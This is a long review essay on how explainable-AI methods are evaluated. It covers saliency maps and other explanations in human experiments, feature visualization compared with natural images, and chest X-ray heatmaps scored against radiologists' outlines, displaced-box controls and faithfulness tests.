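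Forty-seven of the studies compared maps with a no-explanation condition. Of these, 55% found a benefit, 70% found a null effect and 30% found harm. The percentages total more than 100% because one study can find different effects for different pictures or outcomes. A small effect in one condition also counts the same as a large effect in every condition, so the percentages don't show the size of the average benefit.

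Müller sorts the other comparisons into classes:

| Saliency maps compared with | Pattern in the studies |
|---|---|
| Chance (random guessing or random parts of the picture) | Usually better, but never better than guessing in every condition of a study |
| Maps that ignore the model | Better for predicting the AI, no better for classifying pictures |
| Maps of where people look | Equally useful in one study; in another it depended on the method and the picture |
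| Confidence scores | Adding maps sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm |
| Other types of explanation | Usually worse |
| Maps specialised for a task or type of picture | Standard maps were worse |
| Maps combined with other explanations | Standard maps alone were usually worse |
| AI alone | People with maps were usually no better, with some mixed results |

Chance is the easiest baseline to beat. In one experiment, the AI's four possible answers had names such as "class 1", so the heatmaps were the only way to tell them apart. Beating random guesses in such a task shows that the maps contain some information about the answer, but not that they would help someone who can see the label.

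The consistent wins for specialised and combined maps warrant caution. In about half of the publications, the user study evaluated a technical innovation, so the researchers had a stake in the new version doing well. Only 53% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

When people with maps did beat the AI alone, the maps were not clearly responsible, because groups with no maps or deliberately uninformative ones sometimes beat it by a similar amount.

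The review has no class for comparisons with unaided humans. Müller excluded studies of target detection, such as finding a tumour in a scan, because they compared people who had both the AI and its maps with people who had neither. Showing people where to look should be most useful in such tasks, so the review may miss the maps' best use. Müller could have used these studies if they had included a group that saw only the AI's predictions.

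Human-made maps are a tougher comparison than chance, but how much people like them is a poor guide to their value. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people judge an AI's answers to questions about a text. Participants rated human highlights as more helpful than machine highlights. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, though the two groups without explanations scored higher than the group with human highlights.

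### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Studies with medical experts have since given both kinds of result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of an explanation, 31% were for the worse.

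A melanoma experiment published in 2025 contradicts the usual pattern for experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The same dermatologists took part in both phases, so practice could account for some of the gain if the explanations always came second.

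*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) included the unaided group that Nguyen and colleagues lacked. Its 342 participants told two species of sparrow apart with an AI that was right on 80% of the pictures. The AI's explanations listed features it had detected, such as a striped chest. In one condition, people could correct the list and see whether the AI's answer changed.

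| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The picture only | 73% |
| The AI's label | 79% |
| The label and the list of features | 82% |
| The label and a list they could correct | 83% |

Both groups with a list did significantly better than unaided people, but the group with only the label did not. Neither list group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the direct comparison does not show that the list made the difference.

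When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 of 86 people who never corrected the list, the remaining 56 scored 86%, a significant difference from the label-only group (p = 0.049). But people who correct a list may also look more carefully at the birds, and the label-only group still included its less engaged people. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in their other experiment, on fraudulent emails. This is somewhat reassuring, but features of an email are harder to agree on than features of a bird, so being careful may have helped people less there.

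In their second experiment on visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also tested a heatmap. Unaided people solved 24.6% of the puzzles. With the AI, which was right on 60% of them, people solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no significant difference.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated the score of a simple rule, similar to the threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used for AI alone. The rule uses the AI's answer when its top probability is much higher than the second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Applied to the people who had seen the probabilities, it would have raised their score from 60.5% to 69.5%. This gain is larger than any the explanations produced on these puzzles, although the rule has not yet been tested on a new group of people.

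## Explanation types compared with one another

Explanations of different types usually differ in several other ways, including their length, how much they reveal about the model and how much work they demand of the reader. When people do better with one type than another, as they did on ImageNet with nearest images compared with heatmaps, the reason may be one of these differences rather than the type itself.

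### Counterfactuals with and without user control

Researchers often expect interactive explanations, which users can adjust, to work better than static ones. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) object that many comparisons between the two are unfair because people who can adjust an explanation also see more of how the model behaves. If they understand the model better, the cause may be this extra information and not the control. In one experiment the paper cites, people with sliders understood a model of student admissions better than people with a static display, but also took longer.

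Kölmel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe with 64 students of technical subjects to separate the effects of control and information. Each student had 30 minutes to work out how a model classified artificial records of five numbers, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. Because the labels were only letters, students could not guess the answer from general knowledge, as they might have if the records had described income and loans. They could look at ten records and, for any of them, request a set of ten counterfactuals, each showing changes that would have reversed the model's prediction.

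The three groups differed in who controlled the search for counterfactuals:

- In the fixed condition, the program used the same settings every time.
- In the system-randomized condition, the program changed the settings at random with each request, so that some features became more likely to change and others dropped out.
- In the user-controlled condition, students chose these settings with sliders.

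All three groups had the same ten records and could request as many sets as they liked, which is how the researchers equalized the information. The randomized group is the most useful part of the design. Its members saw the variety that comes from changing the settings but had no control over it, so the advantage of user control splits into two parts:

(user-controlled − fixed) = (user-controlled − randomized) + (randomized − fixed)

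The first bracket on the right is the effect of control, and the second is the effect of more varied counterfactuals. Students then took a test in which they named the features that mattered, predicted outcomes for new records and chose the change most likely to reverse a prediction.

| Average | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
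| Students' own rating of their understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

On the test, the equation gives −0.30 = −0.24 − 0.06, and the three groups did not differ significantly. With only about 21 students per group, the means and spreads are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 1.2 points for the fixed interface to one of about 0.6 for user control. A large benefit from control is therefore unlikely on this task, but a small one is possible. The drawbacks of control are clearer. Students with sliders were significantly more frustrated than both other groups. They also found the work more demanding than the fixed group did and rated their own understanding lower.

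Although the groups had equal access to information, they saw different amounts of it. Average activity suggests that students in the fixed group each requested roughly 30 sets of counterfactuals, while those in the other two groups requested 70 or more. The fixed group apparently did as well on the test with less than half the material. A stricter design would show each student in one group the same counterfactuals that a student with sliders had requested, so that the groups differed only in their control over what they saw.

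Kölmel and colleagues had no group without explanations, so comparing the interfaces cannot show whether the counterfactuals taught students anything. The counterfactuals do seem to have helped. The model predicted the same outcome for all ten records, so students without counterfactuals would have had almost nothing to learn from. If the question about features counted for five of the ten points, as the scores suggest, someone who guessed every answer would average about 4.5, and all three groups scored well above that.

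### Rules and examples for insulin advice

Most tasks don't allow this kind of shortcut, because people can learn a lot from the cases and the AI's answers alone. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based explanations with example-based ones and included a group that saw no explanation. The participants were Dutch adults without diabetes who imagined being patients with type 1 diabetes. A fictitious system advised them to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, depending on factors such as sleep, exercise and alcohol.

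The rule-based explanation gave the conditions under which the advice would change. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, but would advise a normal dose above 30. The example-based explanation described two similar past situations, such as a day at 7 degrees when the lower dose proved correct and a day at 31 degrees when the normal dose did. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation by hand.

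Each of the two experiments had 45 participants in three groups. In the first, which tested understanding, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then saw 30 new situations without the advice, predicted what the system would recommend and picked which of three factors decided it. In the second, the system was wrong in a third of cases. Participants learned this from feedback on 18 situations and then chose doses for 30 more, with the advice and any explanation in view.

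| Outcome | Rules compared with examples | Each compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the decisive factor | Rules better (p < 0.001) | Rules better (p < 0.001), examples no different (p = 0.80) |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Own rating of understanding | No significant difference (p = 0.07) | Rules higher (p = 0.001), examples no different (p = 0.28) |
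| Following the advice | No significant difference (p = 0.07) | More often with rules (p = 0.049) and with examples (p < 0.001) |
| Choosing the correct dose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With only the two explanation groups, the experimenters could have reported just the middle column. They would have concluded that rules are better for teaching people which factor matters and that the types are otherwise much alike. They could not have said whether the rules had helped people or the examples had confused them. They would also have missed that both types persuaded people to follow the advice more often, because comparing two groups may not show a change they share.

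Without any explanation, people in the control group still picked the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive, since many people would guess that alcohol or exercise affects the dose. An experimenter who compared the rules group only with chance would have credited the rules with accuracy that people could reach without them.

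The researchers expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy because the advice was often wrong. But as the formula for over-reliance showed, accepting more advice raises accuracy whenever the advice is usually right. The advice in this study was right two thirds of the time, so following it 15 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by 5 points without any improvement in judgement. The groups with explanations chose the correct dose slightly more often, but the difference was not significant, and persuasion alone could have produced even a significant one.

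The rules and examples being compared also did not give participants equal information. A rule states where the advice changes, while two examples show only that the change lies somewhere between them. Participants who saw examples complained that the information was not concise or well arranged, a complaint the other groups did not make. The rules may have worked better because they contained more information in fewer words. Van der Waa and colleagues add that people need time to infer a boundary from examples, so the example group might have done better with more than 18 practice cases.

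### Synthetic images and ordinary photographs

In the next group of experiments, the comparison condition was the better explanation. Researchers who study the inside of an image classifier want to know what makes each unit respond strongly. A unit here is one channel of the network, which might respond to stripes or to dogs' ears. One popular method, feature visualization, starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's response. The resulting synthetic image often looks like a dense pattern of eyes, fur or other textures. A much simpler method is to search a dataset for the photographs that the unit responds to most.

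Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images isolate what a unit responds to. A photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog's face, so a set of photographs may not show whether the unit responds to the eye or to the rest of the face.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic or natural images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all synthetic or all natural. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The researchers included the natural images as a simple baseline.

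In the first experiment, with ten people, participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. The synthetic images are a clear success compared with chance, with a gain of about 32 points, but they are 10 points worse than photographs that anyone can look up. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. Natural images also did better when participants saw only one strongly activating image, and for units that the researchers had picked because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret.

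An obvious objection to this test is that the two new pictures were photographs, so people with natural reference images could match photographs with photographs, while the others had to match a strange synthetic pattern to a photograph. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that supporters of synthetic images had presented their freedom to differ from natural ones as a strength. That is a good answer for anyone choosing a tool, but the test gave synthetic images little chance to show their supposed advantage, because someone who cannot tell whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or its whole face can still pick the photograph with a dog in it.

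Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does require this distinction. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and chose the copy to which the unit would respond more strongly. If one patch hides the eye and the other an ear, it helps to know exactly what the unit responds to. Each condition had 50 participants, recruited online.

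| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two hidden patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |

On the patch task, synthetic images did no better than natural images, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything but the key part blurred. All four did better than no images. Natural images lose their clear lead here, but the result also doesn't support the claim that synthetic images isolate causes better.

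Chance is a misleading baseline for the patch task. People with synthetic images scored 17 points above it, but 10 of those points were available to people who had no reference images at all:

(67 − 50) = (67 − 60) + (60 − 50)

They may have assumed that the network responds to the main object and chosen the copy that left it visible. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that this rule alone would score 63%, and that choosing the copy whose patch hid the plainer part of the picture would score the same. People who saw the synthetic images scored only about 4 points higher than someone could by following either rule with no information about the unit.

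### Later tests with other networks

Both experiments used a single network, Inception V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 human responses on nine networks. In the task with two photographs, natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones for every network. They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs that produced less extreme responses in the units. Accuracy fell sharply with natural images and came close to chance with synthetic ones. The earlier scores of 82% and 92% therefore measure how well people can predict a unit's most extreme responses, which are a small part of its behaviour.

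*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) suggests a reason for the poor results of synthetic images. Through most of its layers, Inception V1 processes synthetic images made for its last layer along very different paths from natural images. A person who studies these synthetic images may therefore be learning about processing that natural images seldom undergo.

Even the 50% baseline in the task with two photographs was too low. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the unit. People scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the network ViT-B/32, rather than the expected 50%. They still had the weakly activating images, so they could reject the test photograph that resembled those and choose the other.

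Correcting the baseline changes which network looks easier to understand. In the 2023 results, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. This reversal is uncertain, because the new baselines alone add an error of about 3 points either way to the 3.4-point difference between the gains. The evidence that chance was the wrong baseline is much stronger, since both new baselines were significantly above 50%.

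The condition without reference images in the first experiment could not have revealed this problem, because it removed the weakly activating images along with the strongly activating ones. But the shortcut does not explain why natural images did better than synthetic ones, since they also did better when Borowski and colleagues ran versions without any weakly activating images.

### Rivals chosen by a method's inventors

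People who invent an explanation method usually choose what to compare it with, and a weak baseline is easy to beat. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, a method for making synthetic images whose balance of coarse and fine detail matches that of photographs. In a test with 174 people, which also used hidden patches, participants did better with MACO than with the older synthetic method. But the older method did not differ significantly from showing no images, so beating it would not be enough to show that MACO's images help.

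The researchers deserve credit for including the group without images, which showed how weak the rival method was. Unlike the 2021 experiment with hidden patches, theirs did not include natural images. Their results support the claim that MACO is the better of the two synthetic methods, but they don't show whether it is better than looking up nine photographs.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared a newer method of making synthetic images with three others, including MACO, and concluded that the newer method's images are more understandable. That is the right comparison for someone who has already decided to use synthetic images. For anyone who hasn't, the method suggests a more demanding baseline, the natural images it starts from. To visualize a unit inside the network, VITAL first collects the pieces of real photographs that are most relevant to the unit. It then spends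 two to three minutes making a synthetic image that produces similar activity in the network. Because users could simply show people the pieces of photographs, the synthetic image is worth making only if people learn more from it.

### When some explanation is required

A designer who has to provide an explanation can reasonably care more about how the types of explanation rank against each other than about how they compare with no explanation. Kölmel and colleagues point to European data protection law, which requires that people receive meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A bank with this duty must provide an explanation, so it needs to know which acceptable one will serve its customers best.

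Direct comparisons can also help researchers find out why explanations work. Ronckers, Conijn and Snijders (2024) set out a plan for reviewing such comparisons in *Comparing Implementations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using End-User Evaluations*. They argue that tests against no explanation have given mixed results because nobody knows which elements of an explanation make the difference. To identify those elements, experimenters have to change one at a time and keep everything else the same. The Karlsruhe experiment comes close to doing this. A comparison between rules and examples is less controlled, unless the experimenter also matches their length and content.

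Even a bank that must explain its decisions has a reason to test a group without explanations. In the insulin experiment, both types of explanation made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong. If a bank found the same effect with its own explanations, it would still have to provide them, but it could add a warning or a second check.

If the bank can afford to test only explanations, a sensible baseline is the cheapest one that satisfies the law, and more elaborate ones should have to outperform it. The trial would probably need to be large, since Haag's pooled data showed no significant difference between types of explanation when the baseline was unexplained AI. If the bank still can't distinguish the types by understanding or accuracy, it can choose by cost and by the effort they demand of customers. By that standard, the fixed interface in Karlsruhe would be a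 better choice than the sliders, which frustrated people more without measurably improving their understanding.

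## Radiologists' outlines as the correct answer

Testing explanations on people is expensive, especially when they are doctors. Researchers in medical imaging therefore often score heatmaps against outlines that radiologists have drawn around the disease. Once the outlines exist, anyone can score a new heatmap method against them without recruiting participants.

Heatmaps are attractive for chest X-rays because the training data rarely show where the disease is. Hospitals have large archives of X-rays with labels that software extracted from the written reports. A label may record fluid around the lungs, but not on which side. A classifier trained on these labels gives a probability for each finding, and a heatmap seems to add the location without anyone having to mark it on the training images.

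### Heatmaps and radiologists on the same X-rays

CheXlocalize, a benchmark from 2022, tests how accurately heatmaps locate findings on chest X-rays. It applies seven heatmap methods to classifiers trained on X-rays from Stanford Hospital: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The ground truth is a set of outlines that two radiologists drew around ten findings on the test images, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions, collapsed lungs and support devices such as tubes.

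As a human benchmark, three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Two experts rarely draw the same outline, so even a very good heatmap would fall short of a perfect score. The benchmark indicates how much of that shortfall is ordinary disagreement between experts.

All seven methods were significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists at locating disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. The table compares it with the radiologists on overlap and hit rate (the pointing game score).

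| Grad-CAM compared with the benchmark radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten findings | 24% lower | 29% lower |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Widest gap (lung lesions) | 76% lower | 66% lower |

These percentages are relative, so on lung lesions the heatmap's overlap was about a quarter of the radiologists'. Lesions were rare in the test set, and the 95% interval for their gap in hit rate runs from 35% to 92%. Heatmaps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. One reason is that Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid and stretches it over the image. If it marks one cell and the lesion fills a quarter of that cell, the overlap is 0.25, even though the heatmap marks the right place.

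Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on only two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air). On consolidation, its overlap was more than twice theirs. The size of the marked regions may explain this better than Grad-CAM's skill at locating the findings. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, reanalysed the two sets of outlines and found that the benchmark radiologists typically marked only 68% as much area as the reference radiologists. An outline of that size cannot have an overlap above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference. Heatmap regions tended to be large, which is an advantage when the reference outline is large too. On hit rate, which does not depend on the size of the region, Grad-CAM did not significantly beat the radiologists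 on any finding.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used the same human benchmark for classifiers trained at a different hospital. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline for 88.8% of findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap did so for 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The convolutional network's heatmaps were 42.5 percentage points short of a perfect score, but the radiologists were also about 11 percentage points short.

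### References that ignore the X-ray

A heatmap can also score well because disease tends to appear in the same places. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues measured this by averaging all the radiologists' outlines in their training and validation data into one fixed map, which they used for every test image. They also trained a U-Net to locate pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and a RetinaNet to locate pneumonia, both directly from the outlines.

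Their score treats each pixel's value in a map as a prediction of whether disease is present there. The score is 1 if the map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one. A random map has a score roughly equal to the fraction of pixels that are diseased.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heatmap methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
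| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, was the only method that did significantly better than the average map on either disease. For pneumonia, XRAI got 0.519, and the average map, which is the same for every patient, got 0.465. Only the difference of 0.054 is evidence that XRAI's heatmaps locate pneumonia in a particular patient better than general knowledge of where pneumonia occurs would.

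The average map uses outlines that the heatmap methods never had, so it is not completely uninformed. Qiu used controls that need no outlines. For each image, Qiu drew a box around the region the heatmap marked, then made three controls by shifting the box, placing it at random and centring it on the image. The box stayed the same size, so any advantage of the original had to come from its position. For each finding, Qiu compared the heatmap with the best of the three controls.

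On ChestX-ray14, a public collection with radiologists' boxes for eight findings, a box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box. Grad-CAM was right 54.7% of the time on average, and the controls were right 40.6% of the time. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box was right every time under an older method, class activation mapping. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so a high score on that finding is not evidence that the heatmap is good.

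A method can score low and still do better than its control. Grad-CAM was right on only 13% of nodules, which are small round spots in the lung, but whenever it disagreed with its control about a nodule, Grad-CAM was right.

Qiu left out enlarged hearts and counted the findings on which each method reliably beat its controls. The two standard methods did so on two to four of the seven remaining findings. Choosing the best of three controls after seeing the results favours the controls, so these counts are probably too low. On CheXlocalize, the standard methods beat their controls on two or three of the eight to ten findings.

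To check that the test was not too hard, Qiu applied it to the benchmark radiologists, who beat their own displaced boxes on as many as seven of eight findings. When Qiu swapped the roles of the two groups of radiologists, treating the benchmark outlines as correct, the count fell to four of eight. The benchmark radiologists' smaller boxes had been easier to beat once displaced, because a small box in the wrong place seldom touches the disease. The radiologists still did better than the heatmaps, but the margin depends on which group's outlines are treated as correct.

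### An honest heatmap with a score of zero

None of these references tests faithfulness. Suppose X-rays with a certain metal marker in the corner come from a hospital where most patients have pneumonia, and a classifier has learned to predict pneumonia whenever it detects the marker. A radiologist has outlined 1,000 pixels of diseased lung on one of these X-rays.

A faithful heatmap marks the corner and has an overlap of 0. An unfaithful heatmap that marks 1,000 pixels of lung, 800 of them inside the outline, has an overlap of 800/1,200, or 0.67. A hospital that chose its heatmap method by overlap would choose the unfaithful one, and its doctors would have no warning that the classifier will fail on X-rays from hospitals with other markers.

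| The classifier uses | The heatmap marks | Overlap with the outline | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | The disease | High | Yes |
| The disease | The marker | Zero | No |
| The marker | The marker | Zero | Yes |
| The marker | The disease | High | No |

A low overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline can mean a bad heatmap or a bad classifier. The CheXlocalize paper acknowledges that its experiments could not determine which was responsible for the poor results. The classifier detected support devices almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.969), yet the peak of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The heatmap method, Grad-CAM, may have failed to show what the classifier used, or the classifier may have relied on other signs that a patient was seriously ill.

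Arun and colleagues give a realistic version of the marker problem, in which a classifier can learn to recognise the chest tube used to treat a pneumothorax. Much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the disease. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a widely available set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. Training a model to concentrate its heatmaps on the tumour would raise the overlap on these scans, but would not show that the model had stopped using the rest of the image.

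Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a network does not necessarily reach its decisions the way a person does, so a human explanation cannot serve as the correct answer. To demonstrate this, they trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions from the test. The model still gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases. A person asked to highlight the important text would certainly include the question, but a faithful explanation of this model would often give it little weight.

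The experiment shows that the model often didn't need the question, though it could have used the question when it was present and reached the same answer another way when it was deleted. But for most of the unchanged answers, deleting the question lowered the model's confidence by less than 0.1, so the question cannot have mattered much.

Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with human explanations is some evidence that an explanation reflects the model. Most explanation methods have no access to human annotations, so any resemblance would seem to come from the model. For X-rays, the displaced boxes weaken this evidence. For enlarged hearts, a box the same size as the heatmap's region but in a different position was still correct every time, so a match there is no evidence that the heatmap's position reflects how the model works.

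Direct evidence also shows that overlap and faithfulness can conflict. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's map by a map from a second network, which was trained without disease labels and marks whatever looks unusual for its position in the chest. On ChestX-ray14, PACE had better overlap than both standard methods at a lenient threshold, but it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed. This is unsurprising, because one of the two maps it multiplies comes from a network that the classifier does not use. Similarly, Arun and colleagues found that XRAI, their best method by overlap, produced maps that changed too little when they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones.

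A heatmap can also stay the same while the diagnosis gets worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's AUC by 8.6% but left its heatmaps unchanged.

### Tests that use the model as the reference

The usual alternative to an outline is a test like Qiu's, which removes parts of the input and records how the model's output changes. The reference then comes from the model's behaviour instead of a radiologist. Ju and colleagues object that this test is itself an explanation method. It judges a feature's importance by removing it, so it favours explanations that work the same way.

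Researchers compared three methods of scoring words in film reviews. One deletes words, one replaces them with likely alternatives, and one puts blanks in their place. Each method came first when the test changed the reviews in the same way the method did, so a researcher could make any of the three the winner by choosing the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists similar choices for images, such as the size of the patches to remove and what to put in their place.

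Because each kind of reference has its own weakness, some researchers now combine them. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined medical models that process both images and text. It compared their heatmaps with displaced and random boxes, compared them with radiologists' outlines, and covered 256 patches of each image in turn. All of these models failed at least one test, while classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three. A model could pass the first two tests because its heatmaps mark places where disease is likely, but it could pass the third only if those places affect its answer.

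Another option is to build the correct answer into the data or the model, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand.

### When the outline is the right reference

The objection assumes that the heatmap is supposed to explain the classifier, but doctors may want it to show them where the disease is. The unfaithful heatmap in the marker example is better for that purpose because it highlights the diseased lung. Arun and colleagues defend their use of outlines on these grounds, noting that clinical researchers use heatmap methods to locate disease even though the methods were not designed for it.

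However, a heatmap meant to locate disease should also be compared with other ways of locating it. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained on outlines, which did significantly better than every heatmap method on both diseases. This is a demanding comparison, because training such a network requires thousands of hand-drawn outlines, while a heatmap needs only a classifier. A hospital without those outlines could reasonably use heatmaps, provided they locate disease better than a fixed map of where it usually occurs.

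The human benchmark is useful as a realistic target, but it is not a strict upper limit, as the consolidation result shows. It measures agreement between radiologists, who could all be wrong about where the disease ends. Both groups of radiologists also knew which findings to look for, so the benchmark does not measure how well they would find disease unprompted.

Outlines could also cover more than the disease. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats agreement with radiologists as a measure of plausibility and proposes several levels of ground truth, from precise outlines of lesions to indirect contextual clues. A heatmap that marks a chest tube would then count as marking a clue instead of missing the disease. This would make the score fairer, but the evaluator would still have to anticipate which clues a classifier might use.

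Other researchers replace outlines with doctors' ratings of the heatmaps. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated heatmaps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Of 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from the older comparison model, 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion. Ratings are quicker to collect than outlines, but they also measure plausibility, and disagreement between raters can't be measured when there is only one.

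Asking clinicians to rate explanations can reveal that an outline would have marked the wrong thing. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heatmaps the lowest average score of the explanation types they rated. One surgeon objected that the heatmaps focused on the most obvious anatomical boundaries and less on the neighbouring areas, which are the most dangerous in an operation. A heatmap that perfectly matched an outline of the anatomy would have the same fault.

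### Catching wrong diagnoses

Doctors might also use a heatmap to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, assuming that a classifier is more likely to be correct when it uses the right part of the image. Overlap with an outline cannot fully test this assumption, because a false alarm has no disease to outline. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, compared with a heatmap spread evenly over the image.

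They trained their classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and also tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. The table shows how well two signals separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Hospital | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Classifier's confidence |
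|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The classifier's confidence detected errors better than the heatmaps did at all three sites, and it needs no heatmap. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the positive findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. An evaluator who tested only the Hanoi X-rays and compared the heatmaps with chance rather than with confidence would conclude that the heatmaps help to detect errors.

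Combining confidence with the heatmap did not help either. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a rule on NIH data that used both, and compared it with a rule that used confidence alone. For a given level of confidence, more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at NIH, so the rule counted concentration against a finding. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed, and including the heatmap lowered the score by 0.023. Across both classifiers and all three sites, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

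Measuring how much of a heatmap falls on the chest is crude, since a heatmap can be entirely inside the chest but on the wrong lung. A radiologist might notice that mistake, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test their heatmaps with people who read X-rays. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for photographs, a heatmap's overlap with human-drawn boxes barely predicted whether people judged the classifier's labels correctly. A similar trial with X-rays would need to include false alarms and show the comparison group the classifier's confidence.

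## Rules planted by the researchers as the correct answer

A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but the classifier may not use that region. To get a reference that reflects the classifier, researchers can plant a rule themselves. They either generate cases whose labels follow the rule and train a model on them, or set a model's weights by hand to implement it. They then score an explanation by how closely it matches the rule. Some researchers use synthetic features in a similar way to test sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal activity into meaningful parts.

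### Models that learn a different rule

Researchers can plant a rule in the data to test explanations of an ordinary trained model, but the model may have learned a different rule. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on two images. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The planted answer included both shapes in each image. The network classified both images correctly, even when the researchers left only the shape near the edge. When they left only the central shape, it was right half the time, no better than guessing.

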